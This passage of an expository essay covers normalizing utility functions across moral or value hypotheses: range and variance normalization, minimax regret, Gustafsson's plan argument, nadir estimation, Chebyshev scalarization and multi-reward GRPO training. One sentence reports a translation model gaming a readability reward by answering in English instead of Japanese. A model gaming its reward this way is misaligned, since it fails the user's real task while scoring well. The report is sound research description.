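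Only range normalization passes all three tests. This surprised Armstrong, who calls it the dumbest of the methods and still prefers max-mean. He sees an agent's job as improving on random behaviour, so he measures how much there is to gain under a hypothesis by the distance from a random policy to the best one. The worst possible outcome seems irrelevant to him, and using it might expose the agent to extortion.

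The max-mean unit is the expected regret of picking an option at random, so a random pick has an expected regret of 1 under every hypothesis. In the example, minimax regret selects C, whose largest regret of 1.08 is the lowest maximum among the options. Every option therefore does worse than a random pick under at least one hypothesis.

Armstrong (2019), in *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, identifies problems with using a random policy. If a program acts by typing the letter A or the sequence B′, it is unclear whether A should count as more likely because it is easier to type by chance. A random policy may also include actions that no hypothesis would recommend. He suggests replacing it with a *random dictator*, which picks a hypothesis according to the hypotheses' probabilities and follows its best policy. If U1 and U2 are equally probable, the random dictator picks A or E with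 equal probability. Its expected value is 50 under U1 and 5 under U2, and adding copies of E does not change these values. One U2 point then counts as 10 U1 points, and minimax regret selects B.

A drawback is that probable hypotheses gain influence twice. If U1 has probability 0.9, the random dictator's expected value is 90 under U1 and 1 under U2. The best options are 10 and 9 points above those values, so one U2 point counts as only 1.1 U1 points. Maximizing expected value then weights the hypotheses by probability again. Minimax regret wouldn't weight them again, but it would now depend on probability. In this case it selects A.

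In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai raises a problem for any scale set under uncertainty. If an agent normalizes total utilitarianism while unsure how large the universe is, it will devote almost all its efforts to total utilitarianism if it then learns that the universe is larger than expected, and almost none if it learns that the universe is smaller. Armstrong considers normalizing separately for each possible size, but this would give total utilitarianism less weight in larger universes. Variance normalization with a fixed prior has the same problem, because its units stay the same when the agent learns that the stakes are higher.

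### Strategic exaggeration

Under range normalization, someone who supplies a utility function can gain influence by misreporting it, giving every option they like a value near 1 and every other option a value near 0. This exaggeration raises the variance, so variance normalization scales the function down. Armstrong reports that Cotton-Barratt showed that variance normalization resists such distortion in some circumstances, when whoever supplies a function doesn't know what the others are. But Armstrong adds that none of the methods removes every incentive to lie.

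This resistance applies to a sum of normalized utilities, and it doesn't protect minimax regret in the example. Suppose the team that supplies U2 knows U1. Its true values for A to E are 0, 5, 6, 8 and 10, but it reports 0, 0, 0, 9 and 10. The false report changes the minimax regret choice from B to D, which the team prefers, under both range and variance normalization. With variance normalization, A, B and C each have a largest regret of 2.14 standard deviations, while D's is 2.05. An agent that collects hypotheses from people with an interest in the result therefore needs an independent check on the values they report.

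### Variance voting in a trolley problem

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, tested variance normalization on simulated agents in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it towards one bystander. The agent had some confidence in both utilitarianism, which counts everyone harmed, and a deontological theory, which judges actions by rules and counts only harm that the agent causes.

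"Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty" compares two methods. In *Nash voting*, each theory has a budget of votes to spend for or against actions, and the theories' voting strategies are trained against each other. In *variance voting*, the agent estimates each action's long-term value under each theory, divides it by that theory's standard deviation, and maximizes the sum weighted by its confidence in the theories. The variance is averaged over the states the agent encounters, so important decisions still count for more than trivial ones.

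Ecoffet and Lehman prove that if votes have a quadratic cost and must be a positive affine transformation of a theory's true preferences, spending the whole budget produces variance voting. Their proof assumes a fixed sequence of states.

With Nash voting, the theory in which the agent had more confidence determined its choice in the basic trolley problem, however many people were on the track. Each theory used its whole voting budget even when it had little at stake. With variance voting, the agent diverted the trolley more readily as the number of people on the track increased. Multiplying the deontological theory's values by 10 changed the decisions of an agent that maximized expected value without normalizing, but not those of the variance-voting agent.

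In another version, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, do nothing, or compromise by diverting the trolley towards two people. Pushing was best according to utilitarianism, and doing nothing was best according to the deontological theory. Under Nash voting, the agent almost never diverted the trolley, while under variance voting the agent did so when it had similar confidence in the two theories.

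The researchers then added a "doomsday" action, with a value of −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under the deontological theory. It was never the best action under either theory, but adding it made the variance-voting agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley. Doomsday raised the variance more under utilitarianism than under the deontological theory, which reduced utilitarianism's influence on the choice among the other actions. Adding doomsday did not affect Nash voting.

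A one-step version of the problem shows the size of the effect. Diverting the trolley is worth −1 under both theories. Doing nothing is worth −X under utilitarianism, where X is the number of people on the track, and 0 under the deontological theory. Suppose X is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10 when we calculate the variances. To save five people, the agent must be about 57 per cent confident in utilitarianism if doomsday is not an option and about 89 per cent confident if it is. Minimax regret has the same weakness. With ten people on the track, an agent using it diverts the trolley if doomsday is unavailable and does nothing if doomsday is available.

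Removing options that are worse under every theory would solve this case, but Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that this would work in more complicated ones. Their evidence is also limited, because they ran each experiment only once, in very simple environments.

### Later tests with language models

Researchers have since used the same scaling to train language models on several rewards at once, usually without mentioning moral uncertainty. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With several rewards, GRPO usually adds them up first, which lets the reward with the largest variance dominate. In an example from *CorrGRPO* (2026), one reward accounts for 91 per cent of the variance of the total.

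In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) divide each reward by its own standard deviation before adding the rewards together. They prove that if K rewards are uncorrelated and the groups of sampled outputs are large, each reward has a correlation of 1/√K with the training signal. They trained models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Ordinary GRPO raised the Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, but its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one sample, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English. MO-GRPO raised both scores slightly, readability to 0.69 and accuracy to 0.66. A separate language model preferred the MO-GRPO model's translations to the original model's 69 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for ordinary GRPO.

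Equal variance doesn't guarantee equal influence over what a model learns. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also normalizes each reward separately and reports better results than GRPO in tool use, mathematics and coding. But when one reward is much easier to earn than the others, the model often concentrates on it, even if it has a low weight. Liu, Dong and colleagues had more success withholding the easy reward until the model did well enough on the hard one.

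The standard deviations also change as training changes the model's answers. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) therefore calculates each reward's mean and standard deviation from the model's answers before training and keeps them fixed. This is a practical counterpart to fixing the scale with a prior.

*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) analyses another problem, caused by correlated rewards. If two rewards rise and fall together, adding them counts their shared variation twice. A correction for this produced higher training rewards than GDPO with three or four rewards, but did not improve accuracy on new problems. In a mathematics task with two nearly identical rewards, the correction gave one of them a negative weight, and the model's score on that reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

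All these methods add the normalized rewards together, so they count a hypothesis twice if the set includes an exact copy of it. Maximin and minimax regret avoid this because the copy never changes an option's lowest value or largest regret.

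## Choosing the options over which to normalize

A utility function's range and variance depend on which options are included, so normalizing by either requires choosing a set of options. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* distinguishes two approaches, using terms from Amartya Sen. *Narrow normalization* considers only the options in the present decision and sets a new scale each time, as Lockhart's principle does. *Broad normalization* considers all the decisions the agent might face and keeps one scale for all of them. The tables for the five-option example have used narrow normalization, which is easier because the agent only needs to know how the present options compare.

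### A disaster that nobody would choose

Suppose the agent in the five-option example gets a sixth option, F, worth −300 under U1 and 3 under U2. (This isn't the F from the proof of Sen's theorem.) Nobody would choose F, since B, C, D and E are all better under both hypotheses. But U1 now ranges from −300 to 100, so we divide U1 by 400 instead of 100.

| Option | V1 without F | V1 with F | V2 | Lowest value without F | Lowest value with F |
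|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.93 | 0.5 | **0.5** | 0.5 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.3 | **0.8** |
| E | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| F | – | 0 | 0.3 | – | 0 |

Maximin and minimax regret both switch from B to D. On the original numbers, F wouldn't change either rule's choice, so the switch comes entirely from the normalization. If rescaling each utility function separately doesn't change a rule's rankings, those rankings must depend on other options, unless the rule violates another condition in Sen's theorem.

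A possible disaster under U1 makes the agent less careful about U1, as the doomsday action did in the trolley experiments. F stretches the range of U1, so D's shortfall of 70 points from A is now 0.175 of the range instead of 0.7. All the options except F have high V1 values, so the choice between them depends mostly on U2.

A worse disaster has a stronger effect. If we gradually lower F's U1 value from 0, both rules switch from B to C at −10, to D at −75 and to E at −400. The agent then picks E, the worst of the original five options under U1, because F, which is much worse under U1, is also available.

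Deleting every option that is worse than another under all the hypotheses would remove F, but not a disaster worth −300 under U1 and 10.1 under U2, because it is the best option under U2. With that disaster in the set, both rules still select D.

### Sepielli's objections to Lockhart

Sepielli (2013) objects that Lockhart's principle makes the ranking of two actions depend on which others are available, as F did for B and D, and that it can assign inconsistent values. Without F, moving from B to C loses 0.25 under V1 and gains 0.1 under V2, so the loss is larger. With F, the same move loses 0.06 under V1, so the gain under V2 is larger. These can't both be correct descriptions of what is at stake. The inconsistency matters less to an agent that uses the scale only to divide influence between hypotheses, since such an agent makes no claim about the real stakes.

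Sepielli calls the principle arbitrary and also objects that it can lead to a course of action worse than another available one. Sepielli (2006) had already objected, in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, that the principle treats theories equally even when they have different amounts at stake.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord consider a similar point their most important reason for preferring broad normalization. Whether to tell a lie may be a minor question under utilitarianism but a serious one under Kantian ethics. Narrow normalization can't represent this, because it gives both theories the same range or variance in every decision.

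### Choices that form a cycle

Their other reason is that every narrow statistical method can produce a cycle when combined with expected value. In their proof, an agent assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to three theories, R, S and T.

| Option | R (0.4) | S (0.3) | T (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If only two options are available, a narrow method can use nothing about a theory except which option it ranks higher. We can therefore give the preferred option 1 and the other 0, whatever the method. The agent then chooses whichever option is more likely to be the better one:

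- Between A and B, it chooses B, which is better under R and T (0.7 against 0.3).
- Between B and C, it chooses C, which is better under R and S (0.7 against 0.3).
- Between C and A, it chooses A, which is better under S and T (0.6 against 0.4).

Range-normalized maximin doesn't produce this cycle. In each pair, each option is worse under at least one theory, so both have a lowest value of 0 and tie. With two options, maximin strictly prefers one only if no theory favours the other, and such preferences can't form a cycle. The same is true of minimax regret.

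But the ties can also lead an agent to a worse option. A and B tie when only those two are available, and so do A and F. An agent that breaks ties carelessly could exchange B for A and then A for F, although B is better than F under both hypotheses.

With more options, maximin can have strict cycles too. It chooses B over D from the original five options, D over C if F is also available, and C over B if the disaster is worth −50 under U1 instead of −300.

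### A plan that is worse under every theory

A cycle is awkward, but it doesn't show that the agent ends up worse off. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that rules that avoid comparing theories can require a plan that is worse in expectation under every theory the agent takes seriously. These rules include Gustafsson and Torpman's rule of following the most probable theory.

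Suppose an agent finds theories T1 and T2 equally probable. It is about to read a new paper that will raise the probability of one of them to 0.6, but it doesn't know which. It will then choose between going up and going down.

| | Value under the theory the paper favours | Value under the other theory |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 1 |
| Down | 4 | 4 |

Narrow normalization gives each theory's preferred option the value 1 and the other option 0. Going up therefore has an expected value of 0.6 and going down 0.4, so the agent goes up regardless of the paper's contents.

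If T1 is correct, the probability that the paper favours T1 is 0.6, so always going up has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Always going down is worth 4. The calculation for T2 is the same, so always going up is worse under both theories. Each calculation assumes that one theory is correct, so the argument doesn't compare value across theories.

This case may seem artificial because the stakes depend on what the paper says. In Gustafsson's second version, a random event unrelated to the evidence determines which decision the agent faces. Going up gains 1 point under one theory and loses 5 under the other. With the same shift in probability, the agent's plan is worth 5.3 under each theory, but always going down is worth 6.

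The argument applies to range and variance normalization over the available options and to every other narrow statistical method, since these methods all give the same result when there are two options. It also applies to choosing the option most likely to be right and to the Borda rule, which scores options by their rank under each theory.

Maximin and minimax regret ignore the probabilities, so they treat up and down as tied after range normalization. They therefore permit the worse plan, and they require it if each decision also includes a disaster like F. Suppose this third option is worth 4 under the theory the paper favours and −100 under the other. Going up then falls short of the best option by only 3/104 of the range under the other theory, whereas going down falls short by the whole range under the favoured theory. Both rules therefore always choose up.

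### Replies to Gustafsson

One reply is that the agent should make a plan at the start and keep to it, which decision theorists call *resolute choice*. Gustafsson objects that the agent would ignore moral evidence it receives later, and that there is no reason to give the starting point special importance.

Another reply is that perhaps the argument should calculate expected value using a probability of one half for each result, whichever theory we assume to be correct, because the agent thinks the results equally likely before reading the paper. Always going up would then be worth 3 in the original example, which is still worse. But Gustafsson shows that this calculation would count against maximizing expected value even if the theories were genuinely comparable. In an example with comparable theories, the paper raises one theory's probability to 3/4. Going up is worth 5 under the favoured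 theory and 1 under the other, while going down is worth 2 and 6, so going up has the higher expected value, 4 against 3. Yet if each result is given a probability of one half, always going up is worth 3 under each theory and always going down is worth 4. Using the probability of each result conditional on the theory gives 4 for always going up and 3 for always going down, which agrees with the agent's choice.

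A third reply is to keep the exchange rate between theories fixed. Gustafsson accepts that an agent who maximizes expected value at a fixed exchange rate, even an arbitrary one, never follows a plan that is worse under every theory. This is a reason to prefer broad normalization.

However, a fixed scale isn't enough for minimax regret. Suppose an agent has three hypotheses, X, Y and Z, already on a common scale, and will face one of three equally likely decisions, each with two options.

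| Decision | Regret of option 1 under X, Y, Z | Regret of option 2 under X, Y, Z |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 3 |
| Second | 0, 2, 2 | 3, 0, 0 |
| Third | 2, 0, 2 | 0, 3, 0 |
| Average | 1.33, 1.33, 1.33 | 1, 1, 1 |

Minimax regret selects option 1 in every decision, because its largest regret is 2, while option 2's is 3. But always choosing option 2 has a lower expected regret under every hypothesis. If the best option is always worth the same amount, maximin also selects option 1. To avoid this mistake, an agent using a worst-case rule must compare whole plans, as well as keeping the scale fixed.

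### What broad normalization requires

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose that broad range normalization should give every theory the same expected range across the option sets the agent might face. The agent calculates this expectation using its prior.

For example, suppose an agent will face either the original five options or those five plus F, and q is the prior probability that F is available. The expected range is 100 + 300q for U1 and 10 for U2, so one U2 point counts as 10 + 30q U1 points. If q is 0.1, it counts as 13, and minimax regret selects C whether or not F is available. The choice now depends on q instead. Minimax regret selects B if q is below about 0.03, C if q is between about 0.03 and 0.25, and D if q is higher.

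This version fixes only the unit, so an agent using maximin also needs a zero point that applies across decisions.

Normalizing over all conceivable options, instead of using a prior, has several problems. Some theories have no best or worst option among them. A theory's value for an option may depend on which other options are available, so the option need not have a single value to include. Sepielli also finds serious flaws in a version of Lockhart's principle that covers all conceivable situations.

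Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord admit that broad normalization is much harder to use, because an agent often has little idea where an option lies among all the options it might ever face. They reply that they are describing what it is correct to do under moral uncertainty, not a practical procedure for deciding. A designer who has to put numbers into a program still needs such a procedure.

The prior is also open to dispute. Gustafsson finds it implausible that what an agent should do now depends on probabilities it held in the past, and cites Marcus Pivato's complaint that the proposal gives no independent justification for weighting options by the prior.

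### Normalizing once over whole policies

A practical compromise is to treat each policy as a single option and normalize once over all the policies available in a given environment, as Turner's proportional regret does. This requires a model of the environment, including how likely each decision is, but not probabilities for every decision the agent could conceivably face.

In Gustafsson's first example, there are four policies.

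| Policy | T1 | T2 | T1 normalized | T2 normalized | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always up | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Always down | 4 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 | **0.67** |
| Up only if the paper favours T1 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Up only if the paper favours T2 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Maximin and minimax regret both select the policy of always going down. Neither rule can select a policy that is worse than another under every hypothesis, because the other policy's lowest normalized value would be higher and its largest regret smaller.

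Gustafsson rejects this approach because it violates *decision-tree separability*, the principle that a choice shouldn't depend on options the agent can no longer reach. Once the paper has favoured T1, the agent's scale still depends on what the agent could have done if the paper had favoured T2. This objection has less force for a designer who chooses a policy before deployment, because all the policies are still available then, but it is more serious if the agent reconsiders its policy later.

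Normalizing over policies also leaves the problem of disasters unsolved. If a robot gets a new tool that it could use to cause a disaster under U1, the range of U1 grows, so U1 has less influence on everything the robot does, even if no sensible policy would use the tool that way. A designer can prevent this by keeping the old range, but then has to justify a scale from an environment that no longer exists.

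### When the available policies change

A guarantee about regret can fail in a new environment even if the scale stays fixed. Suppose only C and D are available in the five-option example. On the original scale, C has a regret of 0 under U1 and 2 under U2, so its largest regret is 2. If A becomes available, C's regret under U1 rises to 55.

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, address this problem for policies that allocate donor hearts. The available policies can change with the supply of donors, the patients on the waiting list and medical practice. Because a regret bound for one set of policies generally doesn't transfer to another, they estimate people's utility functions over a fixed set of hypothetical outcomes. 26 people answered about 40 questions each on average, comparing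 outcomes on six objectives such as life years gained and survival on the waiting list.

They assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of the objectives. If u is the list of true weights and x describes an outcome, its utility is u·x. They scale both lists to length 1, meaning that the squares of the entries add up to 1, and allow no negative entries. The best hypothetical outcome is then the one whose entries match the weights, and its utility is 1. If û is the estimated list of weights, choosing the outcome that matches û has a regret of

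1 − û·u = ½‖û − u‖²,

where ‖û − u‖ is the distance between the two lists. If the largest possible regret over this fixed set is ε²/2, the estimated weights are within ε of the true ones, and the estimated utility of every outcome in the set is also within ε. The outcome that looks best can then fall short of the true best by at most 2ε, whichever of these outcomes turn out to be available.

Estimating one person's weights this way doesn't establish a common unit between people. Zilberstein and colleagues note that a person's preferences stay the same whether the weights have length 1 or add up to 1, but that combining several people's weights requires choosing one convention for everybody. Switching from weights that add up to 1 to weights of length 1 multiplies the utilities of someone who cares equally about all six objectives by about 2.4, but doesn't change the utilities of someone who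 cares about only one. If these two utility functions were value hypotheses, the switch would also multiply every regret under the first by about 2.4, which could change the minimax regret choice.

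## Estimating the best and worst values when there are many objectives

The disastrous option F changed the agent's choice by widening the range of U1. Taking the range over only the Pareto-optimal options prevents this. An option is *Pareto-optimal* if no other option does at least as well under every hypothesis and better under at least one. A to E are Pareto-optimal and F isn't, so adding F doesn't change this range.

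This range comes from multi-objective optimization, in which engineers look for designs that do well on several measures, or objectives, at once, such as cost, weight and strength. Each objective can stand for a value hypothesis. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) distinguishes three lists of values. When higher values are better, the *ideal point* lists each objective's best value, the *nadir point* lists each objective's worst value among the Pareto-optimal options, and the third list gives each objective's worst value among all options. In the five-option example, the ideal point is (100, 10) and the nadir point is (0, 0). If F is available, the third list is (−300, 0), but the ideal and nadir points stay the same.

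### Minimizing the largest weighted shortfall

*Chebyshev scalarization* combines several objectives into a single number. Let zᵢ be the ideal value of objective i and wᵢ a positive weight. We choose the option x that minimizes

maxᵢ wᵢ(zᵢ − Uᵢ(x)).

The difference zᵢ − Uᵢ(x) is the regret of x under hypothesis i, so minimizing the largest weighted difference is minimax regret when the weights are equal. If nᵢ is the nadir value and wᵢ = 1/(zᵢ − nᵢ), it is minimax regret after range normalization over the Pareto-optimal options. In the example, the weights are 1/100 and 1/10, and B wins with a largest weighted regret of 0.5. B still wins when F is available. This method doesn't help against the earlier disaster that was also the best option under U2, because that disaster is Pareto-optimal and lowers the nadir.

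The formula can also leave ties with inferior options. Suppose we add an option worth 60 under U1 and 5 under U2. Its largest weighted shortfall is 0.5, the same as B's, although B is better under U1 and equally good under U2. The new option is only *weakly Pareto-optimal*, which means that no other option is better under every hypothesis. The augmented version of the formula adds a small multiple ρ of the total shortfall:

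maxᵢ wᵢ(zᵢ − Uᵢ(x)) + ρ Σᵢ wᵢ(zᵢ − Uᵢ(x)).

B's total is 0.8 and the new option's is 0.9, so B wins. In *A Review of Nadir Point Estimation Procedures Using Evolutionary Approaches*, Deb and Miettinen set ρ to 0.00001. They warn that, depending on ρ, the formula can also miss some Pareto-optimal options that gain very little on one objective and lose much more on another. Using the total only to break ties avoids this.

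### Options that weighted sums miss

Expected value is a weighted sum of the utilities, and C never has the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. A lottery that gives B with probability 3/8 and D with probability 5/8 is worth 45 under U1, the same as C, and 6.875 under U2, where C is worth only 6. If U2 has any weight, the lottery therefore scores higher than C. The lottery's score is an average of B's and D's, so B or D must also score higher than C. If U2 has no weight, A scores highest.

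*Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that weighted sums miss every option whose values lie on a non-convex part of the *Pareto front*, the values that the Pareto-optimal options achieve. Chebyshev (or Tchebycheff) scalarization can find all of these options. The paper cites a theorem that an option is weakly Pareto-optimal exactly when it solves the Chebyshev problem for some choice of weights.

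One direction is easy to prove. If x is weakly Pareto-optimal and each weight is 1/(zᵢ − Uᵢ(x)), then all of x's weighted shortfalls are 1. Another option could have a smaller maximum only if it were better than x under every hypothesis, and no option is. For C, the weights are 1/55 and 1/4. An option that is best under some hypothesis has a shortfall of 0 there, so researchers often set zᵢ slightly above the best value to avoid dividing by zero.

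An agent that can randomize gains little from this, because it can choose the lottery between B and D, so C is no longer Pareto-optimal.

Some set of weights leads to each possible compromise, which is useful to a designer exploring them but less helpful to an agent that wants the rule to tell it what to do. In the example, minimax regret selects A if one U2 point is worth less than 3 U1 points, B between 3 and 11, C between 11 and 17.5, D between 17.5 and 50, and E above 50. The nadir point sets a single exchange rate, so an error in estimating the nadir point can change the choice.

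### What a payoff table misses

Finding the ideal point takes one optimization per objective, and finding the worst values among all options takes one more for each. The nadir, which is the worst value of each objective among the Pareto-optimal options, is harder to find because those options are usually unknown. Deb, Miettinen and Sharma (2009) wrote that no provable algorithm existed for finding it with three or more objectives, even when all the functions were linear.

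The usual shortcut, in use since 1971, is a *payoff table*. We find the best option for each objective, write down its values on all the objectives, and take each objective's lowest value in the table as its nadir.

This method works with two objectives. If a Pareto-optimal option is the best under U1, no other Pareto-optimal option can be worse under U2, because it would have to be better under U1 to make up for it. *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator* (2026) includes a proof for two objectives in general.

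With three objectives, the shortcut can fail. Consider four options, all Pareto-optimal:

| Option | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Objective 3 | Largest shortfall, payoff-table nadir | Largest shortfall, true nadir | Total shortfall, true nadir |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| P2 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| P3 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| P4 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | **1.33** |

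P1, P2 and P3 are each the best on one objective, so the payoff table contains only them and gives a nadir of 4 for every objective. But P4 has a value of 1 on the third objective, so the true nadir is 1 and the range is 9 instead of 6. P4 has the largest shortfall and loses when the payoff-table nadir is used, but with the true nadir all four options tie on their largest shortfall and the augmented formula selects P4.

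The table can also make the nadir too low. Suppose a fifth option has values of 10, 4 and 0. It ties with P1 on the first objective and is no better on the others, so it isn't Pareto-optimal. If the optimizer returns it instead of P1, the table gives a nadir of 0 for the third objective. *A Multiobjective Approach for Sector Duration Optimization in Stereotactic Radiosurgery Treatment Planning* (2021) prevents this error by optimizing the remaining objectives in turn among the tied options, so that every row of the table is Pareto-optimal. This method doesn't help with P4, which isn't the best on any objective.

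Researchers still use payoff tables. *Non-Extreme Individual Minima for Improved Pareto Front Sampling Efficiency and Decision-Making* (2026) uses one to normalize the objectives and notes that some authors call the resulting point a pseudo nadir. *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization* (2021) argues that the extremes of the Pareto front matter little when we want a single good compromise, and that using the pseudo nadir avoids the work of exploring them.

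The payoff table's range also has a natural meaning for value hypotheses, because it measures how much could be lost under one hypothesis if the agent followed another. The true nadir also takes into account compromises between the other hypotheses, such as P4. It is the right target only for an agent that has already decided to normalize over all Pareto-optimal options.

### Better ways to find the nadir

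Many methods use *evolutionary algorithms*, which keep a population of candidate solutions, produce variations of them and retain the better ones. Deb and Miettinen sort these methods by how much of the Pareto front they try to find. They compare three approaches on a linear problem with three objectives, where the true nadir of the first objective is 3.64 (with the sign reversed so that higher is better).

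| What the method searches for | Solutions evaluated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The whole front | 120,000 | 5.06 |
| The edges of the front, from pairs of objectives | 360,000 | 4.36 |
| Only the extreme points | 6,540 | 3.79 |

A local search from the last estimate then found the true value with 204 more evaluations. The number of points needed to cover the whole front also grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

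In *Boundary Decomposition for Nadir Objective Vector Estimation*, Zheng and Wang search for each nadir value in two layers. To find the worst value of objective i, the inner layer sets that objective's weight to 0 and solves a problem much like Chebyshev scalarization for the others. The outer layer varies the other weights to find the solution that is worst for objective i. In the example with four options, equal weights on the first two objectives lead to P4, which has the true nadir value of 1. A payoff table misses P4 because it corresponds to putting all the weight on one objective at a time.

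The inner layer also adds a small amount of every other objective to each objective, so it never selects an option that is only weakly Pareto-optimal.

Zheng and Wang tested their method on 28 problems with three to eight objectives. On 27 of them, its estimates were significantly better than those of a method that takes the worst values in an evolving population, and on 26 they were better than those of a method that looks for extreme points directly. On one eight-objective problem, the combined error, as a share of the objectives' ranges, was 12.7 for the population method, 0.17 for the extreme-point method and 0.02 for Zheng and Wang's method.

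Their method also lets the user limit how much loss on one objective to accept for a unit of gain on another. This could exclude the disaster worth −300 under U1 and 10.1 under U2, since compared with E it loses 300 under U1 and gains only 0.1 under U2. But such a limit requires a common scale. If we normalize by the ranges without the disaster, the loss is 300 times the gain, so the limit of 100 that Zheng and Wang use in their experiments excludes the disaster. If we include the disaster in the ranges, the loss is only about 76 times the gain, so the same limit does not exclude it.

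### When the scale moves during the search

When the ideal and nadir points aren't known in advance, an algorithm usually estimates them from the solutions it has found so far and updates them during the search. These updates change the estimated exchange rate between the objectives, which can change the selected option even when the newly found option isn't selected itself. Suppose an algorithm has found only B, C and D. The ranges are 40 for U1 and 3 for U2, and minimax regret selects C. When the algorithm finds E, the ranges become 70 and 5, and the selection changes to D. When it then finds A, the ranges become 100 and 10, and the selection changes to B.

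The estimated nadir can move in either direction when a new solution is found. *Budgeted Multi-Objective Optimization with a Focus on the Central Part* (2018) explains that the new solution may extend the front, or it may dominate, and so remove, the solution that currently sets the nadir.

He, Ishibuchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Normalization Methods in Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms*, show that normalizing during the search can help or hurt. They ran the same algorithm with and without normalization on two standard three-objective test problems. On WFG4, whose objectives have different scales, the algorithm without normalization crowded its solutions into one corner of the front, and normalization spread them evenly. On DTLZ3, whose objectives have similar scales, the algorithm did well without normalization and worse with it. DTLZ3 has many local optima, so early estimates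 of the nadir are poor. These estimates distort the scales and misdirect the search, which makes the next estimates worse.

Some solutions particularly damage these estimates because they are nearly the best on some objectives and terrible on others. No other solution in the population dominates them, so they look Pareto-optimal even when they are far from the true front, and their terrible values enter the estimated nadir. Detecting them is an open problem, according to He and colleagues.

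The difficulty is greater when the algorithm looks for one preferred compromise instead of the whole front. In *Effects of Objective Normalization on Regions of Interest*, Mogami and Tanabe (2026) study algorithms that search for the part of the front closest to values the user has requested. In one problem, both objectives are minimized, and the second has a scale ten times that of the first. If the user requests (0.4, 6), the closest point on the front is about (0, 5) when distance is measured in the original units, and about (0.15, 3.5) when it is measured after normalization. Of the ten earlier studies they list, four define the target region with normalization and six without.

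A further test applied a widely used algorithm to problems whose objectives already had equal scales, so normalization shouldn't have changed the target. Normalizing made the results worse on three of the four problems. On one of them, the average error rose from 0.0085 to 0.0919. The algorithm had concentrated on a small part of the Pareto front, so its estimates of the ideal and nadir points came only from that part.

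An agent using minimax regret also looks for a single compromise, so it faces the same problem if it estimates ranges from the candidates it is currently considering. Deb and Miettinen point out that the nadir has to be estimated only once, before the decision process begins, which makes it easier to justify an accurate method that needs a lot of computation. Fixing the scale then also stops the exchange rate from depending on the order in which the agent finds its options.

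### Chebyshev scalarization in machine learning

Most machine-learning systems improve by following gradients, which makes plain Chebyshev scalarization slow to optimize. Only the largest weighted shortfall affects the formula, so the gradient jumps whenever a different objective becomes the worst. Lin and colleagues replace the maximum with a smooth approximation,

μ log Σᵢ exp(wᵢ(zᵢ − Uᵢ(x))/μ),

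where μ is a positive number that controls the smoothing. With m objectives, the result exceeds the true maximum by at most μ log m.

Lin and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this version can still reach every Pareto-optimal solution if μ is small enough. If μ is too large, the formula behaves like a weighted sum. For example, with the weights of 1/55 and 1/4 that lead to C, the smooth formula selects C when μ is 0.1 but B when μ is 1.

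One experiment compared the smooth and plain versions of the Chebyshev method on neural networks that learned three tasks at once from images of indoor scenes. Compared with training a separate network for each task, average performance was 8.5 per cent better with the smooth version, 5.7 per cent worse with the plain one, and 0.9 per cent better when the tasks were given equal weights. Both Chebyshev versions approximate the same objective, so the gap between them probably comes more from the difficulty of optimizing a maximum than from any fault in the worst-case goal.

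In reinforcement learning, *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the plain version to look for all weakly Pareto-optimal policies by varying the weights. This is guaranteed to find them all only if the agent solves the problem optimally for each set of weights. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that, under certain conditions, the smooth version finds all Pareto-optimal policies and excludes those that are only weakly Pareto-optimal.

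Experiments so far don't show that one method is always better. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents with several objectives, reports that the smooth version was the most robust choice on highly non-convex fronts. It compared methods by *hypervolume*, the size of the region of objective values that the discovered policies dominate. This advantage depends on the agent being unable to randomize between whole policies, since a lottery between two policies can achieve any weighted average of their expected returns.

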